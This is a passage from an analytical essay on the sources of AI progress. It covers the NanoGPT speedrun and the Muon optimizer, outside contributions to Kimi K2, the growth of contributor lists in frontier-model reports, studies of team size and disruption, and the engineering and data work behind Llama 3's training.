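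Progress also became more expensive. METR estimated that a 1% speedup cost about $200 of labour before the 19th record and about $2,500, or 16 hours of work, afterwards. No later record gained more than 8%. The early gains were cheap because other people had already done the research behind them. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025, with rough savings of between half a second and four seconds each. The four largest make up half the total, so the savings are skewed, but much less than in the contest as a whole.

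The ledger also credits people who were easy to replace. Koszarsky's switch to FlexAttention contributed more than Muon's first version, but the tool was public and somebody else would probably have tried it within weeks. Muon would have taken others longer to develop, although the Shampoo papers and Bernstein and Newhouse's draft had brought them close to it.

### Outsiders' share of one model

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. It is a good model to study because Moonshot published both a technical report and the model's code. Ten named ideas account for most of its design and pretraining method.

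| Ingredient | Origin | From outside the major labs? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | No |
| Residual connections | Microsoft, 2015 | No |
| Sparse mixture-of-experts | Google, 2017 | No |
| SwiGLU, an activation function | Google, 2020 | No |
| Latent attention, which saves memory | DeepSeek, 2024 | No |
| QK-Clip, which keeps attention scores from growing too large | Moonshot, 2025 | No |
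| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | University of Edinburgh, 2019 | Yes |
| Rotary embeddings | Zhuiyi Technology, 2021 | Yes |
| YaRN, which stretches rotary embeddings to longer texts | Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, 2023 | Yes |
| Muon | Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | Yes |

Outsiders supplied four of the ten techniques. If attention, which came from Montreal, had its own row, the count would be five of eleven. Choosing a model that uses Muon does not inflate the count much, because most rivals use AdamW, which came from universities and would also count. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* gives no count but similarly notes that many of the ideas behind companies' advances in deep learning began in universities and public laboratories.

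Counting rows gives a normalization formula the same weight as the transformer, though. If Muon saves 1.5x at large scale, adding that saving to the 3,360x reconstruction of pretraining progress would make Muon about 5% of the total on a log scale, compared with roughly 69% for the transformer. The table also leaves out the training data, the software that ran thousands of chips together, and most of the training after pretraining. Moonshot's own staff had to build or adapt nearly all of these.

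### Proving an idea at scale

An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and outsiders can rarely afford to test it at that scale. The speedrun's 2025 recipe used 0.73 billion word pieces of text. Moonlight, Moonshot's first large test of Muon, used 5.7 trillion, about 7,800 times as many. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot had to add weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and adjust the update size for each parameter. PyTorch now includes Muon among its standard optimizers and offers both Jordan's and Moonshot's ways of setting the step size.

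Moonshot's success with Muon also depended on several conditions that happened to coincide, according to *Dion3* (2026). Older versions of the training software stored data in a way that suited Muon by chance. Moonshot's design kept most of the matrices small, and the company divided work among its chips in a way that spread out Muon's extra calculations with little overhead. Those calculations grow quickly with matrix size, so a laboratory with a different design might have tried Muon and given up.

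Jordan has conceded that some speedrun methods probably won't scale, but pointed out that nobody can fully prove that a method works "at scale", since there is always a larger model. An October 2024 version of the speedrun, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the largest GPT-2 for $233 instead of $576. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a better model than that GPT-2 for about $73, and credited many of the latest improvements to the speedrun (quoted in Willison 2026). These are still small models. Gundlach found that the speedrun's gains were slightly larger on small models than on bigger ones, and that none of its techniques clearly saves more as compute grows, the way the transformer does. METR thinks Muon might be an exception.

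Muon has nevertheless spread. Cunningham and Shetty list GLM-4.5 (355 billion parameters) and Arcee Trinity (400 billion) among the models trained with it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites a blog post and a code repository for it, because Jordan, Jin and colleagues never published *Muon* (2024) in a journal or at a conference. *Gram Newton-Schulz* calls it the emerging optimizer of choice for the most advanced models. Outsiders developed the idea in runs that cost a few dollars each, but it took a company with thousands of times more compute to convince others to trust it.

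### Failed attempts and private discoveries

A list of five successes leaves out the people whose ideas failed. The speedrun gives some sense of how many there are. Three Yale students worked on it for a course project, which they described in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). They tried a couple of dozen ideas, including four newer optimizers, and most made things worse. The one that worked took about 15 lines of code and cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. Two prolific contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

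The speedrun contest took little labour or money. METR put the total labour up to April 2026 at about 1,650 hours, less than one person's working year, although that excludes the published research contestants drew on and probably misses some failed attempts. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But the speedrun is the one hobby contest that produced an optimizer for trillion-parameter models, so its record is weak evidence of what the next group of volunteers should expect to achieve.

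The major labs may also have found some of these techniques first and kept them secret. That seems unlikely for three of the five. Google adopted rotary embeddings, and Meta adopted DPO and drew on FlashAttention. Both credited the outsiders in their reports, and they would have had little reason to do this if they already had something as good. Adam appeared before the labs kept many secrets. Muon is harder to judge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published little about the optimizers behind their recent models, and Google researchers had been working on Shampoo since 2018. OpenAI later hired Jordan, which could mean that it lacked anything like Muon or only that it wanted the person who made it.

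If Google already had an equivalent, Muon made almost no difference to Google's models. For Moonshot and Arcee, the difference was still whatever Muon saved them until someone else would have published something similar.

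## Who is credited with building a frontier model

Muon came from outsiders, but Moonshot's staff still had to build Kimi K2 around it. Counting the people who build such a model would help show whether progress depends on a few people or many. The obvious source is the list of authors or contributors in the model's technical report. The longest of these lists had three names in 2012 and more than three thousand in 2025. Part of that growth comes from larger teams, and part comes from companies changing their rules about whom to name.

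### Counting the names

In older papers, the count is the number of authors, but later reports need more care because they separate people by role or time spent. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 68 people at Meta as scientific leaders, technical managers, core contributors or other contributors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists anyone who worked on the model for at least a fifth of the project, and counts those who worked on it for at least two thirds as core contributors.

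The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) names employees of every sort, including lawyers. *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (both DeepSeek, 2026) list researchers and engineers separately from business and compliance staff. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses similar groups for a South Korean model that had government support. The table includes all these groups. Its figures for Google's Gemini models come from an Ars Technica article, *Google hides secret message in name list of 3,295 AI researchers*.

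| Date | Model | People named | Whom the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 3 | Authors |
| 2017 | Transformer | 8 | Authors |
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 4 | Authors |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 6 | Authors |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 31 | Authors |
| 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 67 | Authors |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | About 280 | All named employees |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 68 | Leaders, core and other contributors |
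| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | 1,350 | Authors |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 | More than 500 | Core and other contributors |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | About 200 | Researchers, engineers, data annotators and business staff |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | 3,295 | Authors |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | 318 | 270 in research and engineering, 48 in business and compliance |
| 2026 | A.X K2 | 43 | 18 in model engineering, 20 in data, 2 in computing infrastructure, 3 in business and compliance |
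| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | About 590 | About 465 in research and engineering, 125 in business and compliance |

Llama 2 and Gemini 1.0 came out five months apart, and Google credited 20 times as many people as Meta did. Gemini was more ambitious because it handled images, sound and video as well as text, but it probably did not take 20 times as many people to build. A rise or fall from one row to the next is therefore weak evidence of a change in the number of people needed, unless the same company drew up both lists by the same rule.

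### Who did what on GPT-4

OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 are more informative than most. They divide the work into six areas, list people under dozens of specific tasks, and give each core contributor a title.

| Area | Core contributors | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 18 | Preparing the text, running the supercomputer, designing the network and training it |
| Long context | 4 | Enabling the model to handle longer passages |
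| Vision | 14 | Enabling it to interpret images |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment | 23 | Collecting people's judgements of answers, and training the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests |
| Evaluation and analysis | 14 | Measuring what the model can do and looking for dangerous behaviour |
| Deployment | 19 | Running the model efficiently, building products and dealing with misuse |

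Seven people held core positions in two areas, so 85 people, about 30% of everyone named, held the 92 core positions. The other 195 or so appear only under particular tasks, many of them only once.

Pretraining involved 68 people. Ten of them got the computing cluster working at the necessary size, and 14 worked on the software that divides one model among thousands of chips. Eight worked on hardware correctness, which means catching chips that produce wrong results without visibly failing. Fifteen worked on the network's architecture and the optimizer. The longest list, for data, has 36 names. Two of them also appear under legal work, presumably because somebody had to decide which text the company could use.

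OpenAI credited 24 people with "training run babysitting", which means watching the run and fixing whatever goes wrong. Fifteen of the 18 core pretraining contributors did this, and two of the other three had the title of manager. Seven of the 15 people who worked on architecture and optimization did it too. Many of the people who designed the model therefore also kept its training run going.

Core contributors made up 11 of the 14 people on training software and seven of the eight on hardware correctness, but only five of the 36 on data. About 15 people did a large share of the infrastructure work, while a much broader group prepared the data. This difference is hard to see from the total of 280 alone, though it doesn't measure the quality of anyone's work.

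The training that follows pretraining looks more like the data work. OpenAI credited 39 people with contributing datasets for it, 24 with building the systems that collected and stored the data, and 12 with the main training runs. For evaluation, about 60 employees tried to make the model misbehave, and eight checked whether test questions had leaked into the training text. In deployment, 14 people worked on the website and another 14 worked on communications, one fewer than worked on architecture and optimization.

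GPT-1 had four authors in 2018. By GPT-4, five years later, the team had grown about fourfold counting only the 15 people on architecture and optimization, 17-fold counting everyone in pretraining, and 70-fold counting everyone named. The 17-fold figure is probably the fairest, since the four people behind GPT-1 also had to prepare data and train the model. Even that may be too high, because other OpenAI staff probably helped them without becoming authors.

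### Why the lists grew

One reason is that training now has more stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a set of open models, lists separate data teams for pretraining, "mid-training" on more specialised material, and post-training, with 11, 17 and 30 members respectively. (Neither K2-Horizon nor A.X K2 is related to Moonshot's Kimi K2.) Only 35 different people fill those 58 places. Seven of them are in all three teams, and one person leads all three. Adding up the team sizes would therefore overstate the number of people by about two thirds.

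Models have also become products. GPT-1 was a research result that few people outside the field used, so it needed no website, abuse monitoring or pricing staff. Each new product can also bring another list of credits. When OpenAI released image understanding to the public, it published a separate list, *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), which repeats several people from the vision part of the GPT-4 list, including the overall co-leads.

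Norms of credit have also changed, and companies now often credit people for indirect help. The AlexNet paper listed three authors, who did not include any of the tens of thousands of paid online workers who had helped to label the ImageNet photographs it relied on. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Samuel Bowman led the project and did all the experimental work not credited to someone else. A few colleagues had specific roles, and everyone else on the author list had helped to build the unpublished models or the infrastructure that the project used. Anthropic had not published a paper about those models, so the people who built them were credited in this one.

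### DeepSeek's shorter lists

DeepSeek is the usual example of a small team competing with much larger ones. It named about 200 people for V3 and 318 for V4, less than a tenth of the number Google named for Gemini 2.5, though Google was counting people from a much larger company with many more products. A company can evidently produce a strong model without 3,000 contributors. But DeepSeek estimated in its V4 report that the model was about three to six months behind the leading ones, and following is easier because others have already shown what works.

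DeepSeek's list then nearly doubled within months. Between V4 and V4.1-Flash, the number of researchers and engineers rose by about 70%, and the number of business and compliance staff rose 2.6-fold. Some of the extra names are there because DeepSeek trained a new vision network so that V4.1-Flash could interpret images. The company might also have hired quickly or loosened its rule for whom to list. The boundary between the two groups isn't firm, since six people listed under research and engineering for V4 were listed under business and compliance for V4.1-Flash.

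The individual techniques inside these models have much shorter author lists. V4 uses a modified form of the ResNet's shortcuts, and the paper that introduced it had 20 authors. A paper on how to spread work evenly across the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, a method that DeepSeek also used in V4, had five. The same company can therefore look like a large team or a small one, depending on whether we count the people behind a model or the people behind one of its ideas. (Whether small teams produce more novel work is a separate question.)

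### What a name on a list means

Most of the recent contributor lists don't show who mattered most. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024), which describes a family of small open models, lists core contributors separately from the rest. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has a single alphabetical list, in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, comes between Jitendra Harlalka and Anja Hauth. Apple thanked its contributors "in random order" in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). Google arranged the first 43 names on the Gemini 2.5 paper so that their initials spell "GEMINI MODELS CAN THINK AND GET BACK TO YOU IN A FLASH".

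Even the GPT-4 credits can understate a researcher's influence. Alec Radford was the first author of both GPT-1 and GPT-2, but in the GPT-4 credits he has no title and is listed under pretraining data and vision architecture. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, appears with the chief executive, Sam Altman, under "additional contributions", which also covers legal work and communications. A reader who knew only these credits would not guess that either Radford or Sutskever had shaped the whole series of models. The credits list tasks for one model, so they leave out work on earlier models and decisions about what the company should attempt, which may have been the two researchers' main contributions.

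OpenAI's credits for reasoning research on o1 begin with 21 "foundational contributors" and seven leaders, followed by a longer list of core contributors. Sutskever is one of the 21, although he had left the company four months before the release. The list suggests that a fairly small group was responsible for an advance that may have been as valuable as the transformer. But it reflects OpenAI's own opinion of its staff, and some people had an interest in where the company drew the line because being on the list helps a person's career.

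Many people who helped build a model appear on no list. OpenAI thanked its finance, recruiting, operations and executive-assistant teams for GPT-4 without naming their members, and thanked Microsoft for the computing. DeepSeek listed data annotators as a separate group for V3 but not for V4. Some lists include people who have since left the company. DeepSeek marked ten of V4's researchers and engineers as having left, and *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (Abadji, Abdin and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Poolside's former employees. A company that dropped such people from its list would appear to have had a smaller team than it did.

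Some contributor lists may be disappearing. The title page of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists only the company's name. A system card is mainly a safety document, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI has stopped crediting individuals. The fullest lists from 2026 come from developers that release their models for download, such as DeepSeek, and not from the companies with the strongest models. There is now less information for comparing team sizes at the frontier than there was in 2023.

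### Authorship and actual work

Research on ordinary scientific papers gives some idea of how much authorship can differ from the work each person did. Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, used LaTeX macros to infer who worked on which passages. LaTeX is a typesetting language that many scientists write papers in, and macros are shortcuts they can define for themselves. People tend to reuse their macros, so if one from an author's earlier papers turns up in a new joint paper, that author probably wrote or edited the passage containing it.

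In a 2012 paper by two physicists, Huber and Lindner, the method matched 40 macros to Lindner and eight to Huber, so it credited Lindner with five sixths of the writing. Yang and colleagues applied it to 730,914 papers from 1991 to 2023. The number of macros fell steadily from the first author to later ones, but in large teams the last author contributed more than those in the middle. First authors worked mostly on technical parts such as methods and results, and last authors on introductions and discussions.

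This fits the usual convention in computer science, in which the first author leads the work and the last is the senior adviser. Readers can learn something about who did what from a short author list in a meaningful order, but not from an alphabetical one. In economics, where authors often use alphabetical order, Yang and colleagues found almost no relation between an author's position and contribution. They took this as a sign that their method works, since economists who list names alphabetically are presumed to have contributed equally. But they would have found the same thing if one author in each team did nearly everything, because alphabetical order doesn't predict who that author is.

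Yang and colleagues checked the method against nearly 1,300 published statements of who had done what. About 88% of the people it identified as writers had claimed that role, but it found only 69% of the people who had claimed it. They also compared its results with the full editing history of two papers and found a correlation of 0.50, based on only 14 cases. The method also favours people who already have many macros on record. Lindner had 195 and Huber had 26, so Lindner's work was easier to detect.

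Using the writing in a frontier model's report to identify who built the model would be even harder, because writing is a small part of the job. OpenAI credited just under 30 people with the content of the GPT-4 report and the accompanying blog post, about a tenth of everyone it named, so a method that identified every writer perfectly would still miss most of the people who built the model.

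## Small and large teams in research

A frontier model has hundreds or thousands of credited contributors, but many of its techniques come from papers with fewer than ten authors. This fits a common belief that small groups start new directions and large groups develop them. Researchers have tested this belief on tens of millions of papers, mostly with the disruption index.

### The disruption index

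A new paper may replace the work it built on, or it may add to that work. The index tries to tell these apart by looking at what later papers cite:

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *n*ⱼ is the number that cite the new paper and at least one of its references, and *n*ₖ is the number that cite at least one reference but not the new paper. The score is 1 if all of these papers cite the new paper and none of its references, and −1 if they all cite the new paper along with at least one of its references.

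Suppose six later papers cite the new paper but none of its references, two cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and twelve cite its references but not the paper. The score is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2, which makes the paper mildly disruptive.

A paper with a low score can still be important. More than 1,000 people signed the paper that reported the first detection of gravitational waves, which led to a Nobel Prize. The sociologist James Evans told The Conversation that the work "could possibly have been the most conservative experiment in history", because it tested a hypothesis Albert Einstein proposed alone a century earlier.

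### The case for small teams

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, calculated the disruption index for about 42 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, as well as for patents and software projects. *Nature* published a revised version in 2019. Disruption fell with each additional team member. As teams grew from one person to fifty, it fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software, according to AcaWiki's summary of the published version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*.

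Solo authors and five-person teams were equally likely to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but solo authors were 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Teams of ten did better on citations but rarely wrote highly disruptive papers.

People who like to work alone may also choose different problems. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues compared papers the same author wrote in teams of different sizes, and about two thirds of the effect remained. More than 60% remained when they also controlled for topic, which they inferred from each paper's title and abstract.

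The remaining effect is tiny in absolute terms. For the same author, each additional team member lowered the score by about 0.00018, so going from one author to fifty would lower it by about 0.009 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most papers score very close to zero, so even this small change can move a paper past many others in a ranking.

Small teams also tended to cite older and less popular work, while large teams cited recent, highly cited papers. This finding doesn't use the disruption index, so criticisms of the index don't apply to it. But small size alone may not make a team disruptive. Small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, perhaps because they had to propose safe projects to win the money.

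### Longer reference lists

The main objection to the index is that its value depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose the paper in the earlier example had ten more references but was otherwise unchanged. One of the six papers that cited it but none of its original references also cites one of the added ones, and another 20 papers cite the added references but not the paper itself. The score falls from 0.2 to (5 − 3)/40, or 0.05, though the research is the same.

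Reference lists have grown a great deal. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) report in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. They also found a natural test in *PNAS*, which from 2011 published some articles in a longer, online-only format. These articles had 39% more references than the others but were otherwise similar. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references explained the whole difference.

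Larger teams cite more references, which lowers their scores on the disruption index. When Petersen and colleagues controlled for references and citations in 7.8 million articles, disruption rose slightly with team size. They consider the difference between teams of 2 and 25, which was 0.09 standard deviations, to be noise.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that this analysis counted citations for only five years after publication, and that papers by small teams take longer to gain recognition. They reproduced the positive effect with a five-year window, but it turned negative when they counted citations for ten years or more.

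Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size at every citation window from two to thirty years. When they shuffled the citations at random, which should remove any real disruption, the disruption index still showed about 85% of its usual decline as reference lists grew.

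Huang and Xie propose calculating the index against one reference at a time and averaging the results. They tested this version on papers that had won awards or other expert recognition. Conferences give Test of Time awards to older papers that proved influential. The new measure ranked computer science papers with these awards above a randomly chosen ordinary paper 94% of the time, compared with 55% for the standard index and 50% expected by chance. On the new measure, the average score rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

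The new measure may partly reflect how often a paper is cited. A paper with 1,000 citations scores 0.94 against a reference with 50 citations if ten later papers cite both. If the paper had only 20 citations, it would score 0. Award-winning papers and papers by large teams usually have many citations, so both results could come partly from citation counts. Huang and Xie also caution that they have not shown that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive.

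The effect of team size is small, and its direction depends on how researchers handle reference lists. LMU Munich's *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* reports many versions of the same analysis, run to see how much the choice of method matters. Small teams did score higher on the disruption index, but the gap was very small in some versions and too small overall to guide science policy. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*.

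### Missing references

Database errors can also distort the index. If a database lists no references for a paper, *n*ⱼ and *n*ₖ are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, checked 100 such papers and found that 93 had references the database had failed to record.

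Holst and colleagues were criticising a different claim, that science as a whole has become less disruptive since 1945. Missing references are more common among older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was. Park, Leahey and Funk, who made the original claim, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that a large decline remains after excluding papers without references. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides.

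This dispute matters less for comparing team sizes, because the standard index still fell as teams grew when Huang and Xie left out every paper with fewer than five references. Long reference lists are therefore a bigger problem for that comparison than missing reference lists.

### Leaders, helpers and stars

Two teams of the same size can work very differently. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) measures this with the "L ratio", the share of a paper's authors who led the work, for example by conceiving, designing or writing it, rather than only collecting data or giving comments. A team of five with two leaders has an L ratio of 0.4. The study used 89,575 statements in which authors described their contributions to train a program that estimated the ratio for 16.4 million other papers.

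Xu and colleagues found that flat teams, in which a large share of authors led, were more likely than hierarchical ones to combine topics that rarely appear together. Flat teams' papers got fewer citations in the first ten years but more over twenty. The pattern held for the same researcher working in flat and hierarchical teams of the same size. Hierarchical teams helped their leaders publish more, while the people below them published less.

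The novelty result is more reliable than the disruption results because it depends on topics rather than the length of reference lists. However, the estimated L ratios are rough, and their correlation with the ratios from authors' own statements is 0.66. Xu and colleagues also say the direction of causation is unclear. A team with an unusual idea may need more of its members to think about it, whereas a team with a settled plan can hand out tasks.

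Who works with whom also matters. *The Simple Economics of Discovery* (Banchio and Carnehl, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which research is a search for a match between a problem and a method that solves it. Researchers divide limited time between exploring problems and learning methods, so two people with different strengths do better together. But a strong partner adds less to someone who is already strong. When researchers in the model are free to choose their partners, the strong ones still team up with one another, which leads to fewer discoveries overall than if they had worked with weaker colleagues.

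Suppose a team of two strong researchers has a 50% chance of making a discovery, a mixed team 40%, and a team of two weak researchers 20%. Two strong and two weak researchers would then make an average of 0.8 discoveries in mixed teams and 0.7 if the strong ones worked together. But if teammates share credit equally, a strong researcher can expect credit for 0.25 discoveries with a strong partner and 0.20 with a weak one, and so has a reason to choose the strong partner. An employer could fix this by paying strong researchers extra to join mixed teams, since the additional discoveries could help cover the cost.

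The conclusion reverses if abilities multiply, as they do in Shockley's account of scientific productivity. If a strong researcher has an ability of 3 and a weak one has an ability of 1, two matched pairs produce 9 + 1 = 10, and two mixed pairs produce 3 + 3 = 6. A company that gathers its best people in one group is then using them well. It isn't clear which assumption is closer to the truth in AI research.

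### Evidence from AI papers

There is little direct evidence on team size in AI. Wu and colleagues' data cover only journal articles, while researchers in computing and engineering publish mainly at conferences. Those two fields were consistent exceptions to the pattern Wu and colleagues found.

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, mainly compared companies with universities, using AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Industry papers scored 42% higher on average on the disruption index than academic papers, while academic papers in 2020 combined earlier work in more unusual ways. Both differences remained after controls for team size, subfield, seniority and prestige. The two measures evidently capture different things, so a paper that counts as "novel" in one study may not in another.

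Liang and colleagues also found that AI teams grew steadily from 2005 to 2020 and that disruption rose sharply after 2010. If larger teams made the field less disruptive, we would expect the opposite. But AI changed in many other ways over those years, and a young field has less earlier work to cite.

The best-known designs came from small teams, ranging from two authors for the LSTM to eight for the transformer, while the reports on scaled-up models such as GPT-3 and Gemini 2.5 list dozens or thousands. Part of this pattern would appear even if team size made no difference, because small teams write almost all papers. In Wu and colleagues' data, fewer than 1% of journal articles on AI had more than six authors. By that standard, the transformer's team was unusually large, although AI teams had grown by 2017.

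Small and large teams also do different kinds of work. A few people can test a new design on a modest model, but training a frontier model takes specialists in data, chips and software. Those specialists would not necessarily have had fewer ideas in groups of four. The contrast has limits, since GPT-3 mostly scaled up an existing design yet changed what many language researchers worked on.

### Team size when AI does some of the work

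AI may change how many people a research team needs, but the evidence so far is mixed. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, cites work that links the use of AI in science to larger teams. *Smaller, Younger, and More Impactful* (2026), a study of 147,074 papers, links AI-assisted writing to smaller teams.

Fourie's model allows for both. A laboratory has one leader, who supplies judgment, and a number of helpers, who write code, run experiments and collect data. As AI takes over some of the helpers' tasks, research becomes cheaper and the laboratory does more of it, but people do a smaller share. The number of helpers is proportional to

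$$(1-\sigma)\,\bigl[1-(1-r)\,\sigma\bigr]^{-1/(1-\beta)}$$

where σ is the share of tasks that AI does, *r* is the cost of having AI do a task relative to a person, and β measures how much output rises with the amount of work. Fourie uses *r* = 0.1 and β = 0.6 as a benchmark, so 10% more work yields about 6% more output. When AI does half the tasks, the laboratory does about 4.5 times as much work as before and employs 2.2 times as many helpers. Their number peaks at about 6.5 times the original when AI does 93% of the tasks. At 99% it is back to 2.5 times, and at 100% the leader works alone.

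If AI could do all of a team's tasks, Fourie expects team size to peak in early 2027 based on AI's abilities alone, or in mid-2028 allowing for slow adoption. Fourie extrapolated both dates from trends in software tasks. In records of 2,279 lead researchers up to the end of 2025, Fourie found no detectable effect of AI on team size, but researchers had only just begun to use coding agents widely by then.

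In the benchmark, teams never shrink if more than about 7% of their tasks will always need a person. Fourie ranked 30 fields by how much physical work they involve, as a stand-in for this share. Only seven, including algebra and theoretical computer science, fell below the threshold. AI came tenth, which would mean its teams keep growing. But the ranking is a weak basis for that prediction, because a task might need a person for reasons other than physical work.

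The model also lets a laboratory buy as much extra work as it wants at a fixed price. AI companies have a limited supply of chips, so cheaper coding could give them more experiments than they can run. Lowering β to 0.3, so that extra work yields less, is one way to represent this limit. The number of helpers then peaks at only about a quarter above the original number, when AI does about 74% of the tasks.

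## Engineering and data work compared with new ideas

A paper can describe a new network design in a few pages, but a company needs months of other work to train a frontier model with it. Its staff must clean trillions of words of text, divide one calculation among thousands of chips, and keep those chips running for weeks. Most of the people OpenAI credited with pretraining GPT-4 did this kind of work. If this work accounts for much of AI progress, many more people have contributed to that progress than those who wrote the famous papers.

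### From an idea to a trained model

Meta described this work in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2.

Most of that text started as web pages. Meta's engineers wrote their own program to extract the main text of each page, then removed repeated web addresses, near-identical documents, and any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. The rule about lines also deleted some good but common text, but it helped in tests, so they kept it. To judge quality, they had Llama 2 grade a sample of documents against a written description, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades. They chose the mix of subjects by training small models on different mixes and predicting how a large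 model would do on each.

The trained model is too big for any one chip. It takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and each of Meta's GPUs had 80 gigabytes of memory. Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs and ran 128 copies at once on different text, using 16,384 GPUs in total. The copies have to pool their results at every step, so one slow chip can delay thousands of others. Meta's engineers modified Nvidia's communication software to reduce the waiting, partly by giving priority to short control messages. After this tuning, the chips did about 41% of the arithmetic they could do in theory.

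Rounding errors are another problem. Training runs faster with 16-bit numbers, but a common 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits and rounds 256 + 1 to 256. A long sum of small adjustments can drop many of them this way, so Meta did those sums in 32 bits. Its engineers found several numerical faults by dividing the same training job among the chips in different ways and comparing the losses, which should have matched.

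Little of this counts as better methods in the usual statistics. Compute-equivalent gains are measured in FLOPs, so if engineers raise their chips' output from 20% to 40% of the theoretical maximum, the gain is recorded as twice the compute with the same "algorithm". FlashAttention is mostly missing from the figures for the same reason. For Llama 3, Meta passed over a mixture-of-experts design, which was known to use less compute, and chose an ordinary transformer because it expected training to be more stable. It attributed the model's gains over earlier versions mainly to better data and larger scale.

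### 466 interruptions in 54 days

During one 54-day stretch of the 405-billion-parameter training run, Meta logged 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours. It had planned 47 of them, for things like software upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
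| Unplanned maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other parts of the servers | 21 | 5% |
| Unknown | 7 | 2% |

(Meta's text puts GPU faults at 58.7%, which does not match its own counts.)

GPU faults stopped the job about five times a day, although each chip caused an interruption only about once in nine years, assuming all 16,384 were in use throughout. The GPUs ran in lockstep, so one failure could force the whole job to restart.

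The standard defence is to save the model's state regularly and restart from the last copy. Suppose saving pauses training for *s* minutes, the engineers save every *T* minutes, and an interruption comes every *M* minutes on average. Each interruption wipes out about half an interval of work, so the fraction of time lost is roughly

$$\frac{s}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

The best *T* is √(2*sM*). With Meta's *M* of 167 minutes and a one-minute pause, that means saving every 18 minutes and losing 11% of the run. If the engineers cut the pause to six seconds, they can save every six minutes and lose 3.5%. Restarting also takes time. If it had taken an hour after each of the 466 interruptions, the run would have lost 36% of its time.

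Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and its staff had to intervene significantly only three times because they had automated the rest. Six of the GPU faults were silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. Someone had to build the tools that catch these faults, and that kind of work probably wins few prizes.

### Better text or better models

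In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge points out that Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better, and argues that the difference comes almost entirely from the data. He admits that he is arguing from experience and offers little detailed evidence. He suggests testing the claim by training old and new recipes on old and new text to see where the gains come from.

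Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, and his co-author Han published a version of that test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public model recipe and one public text dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in optimizer, normalization, word-order encoding and much else. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a set of pages linked on Reddit, to a far larger web collection whose makers had trained a classifier to predict which documents would improve a model. Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations at one compute budget, and fitted curves from runs at budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

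The researchers scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because a model's loss depends on the text it has to predict, so they could not compare losses. They then worked out how much less compute a model needed to reach the same score with a newer training recipe or newer training text.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
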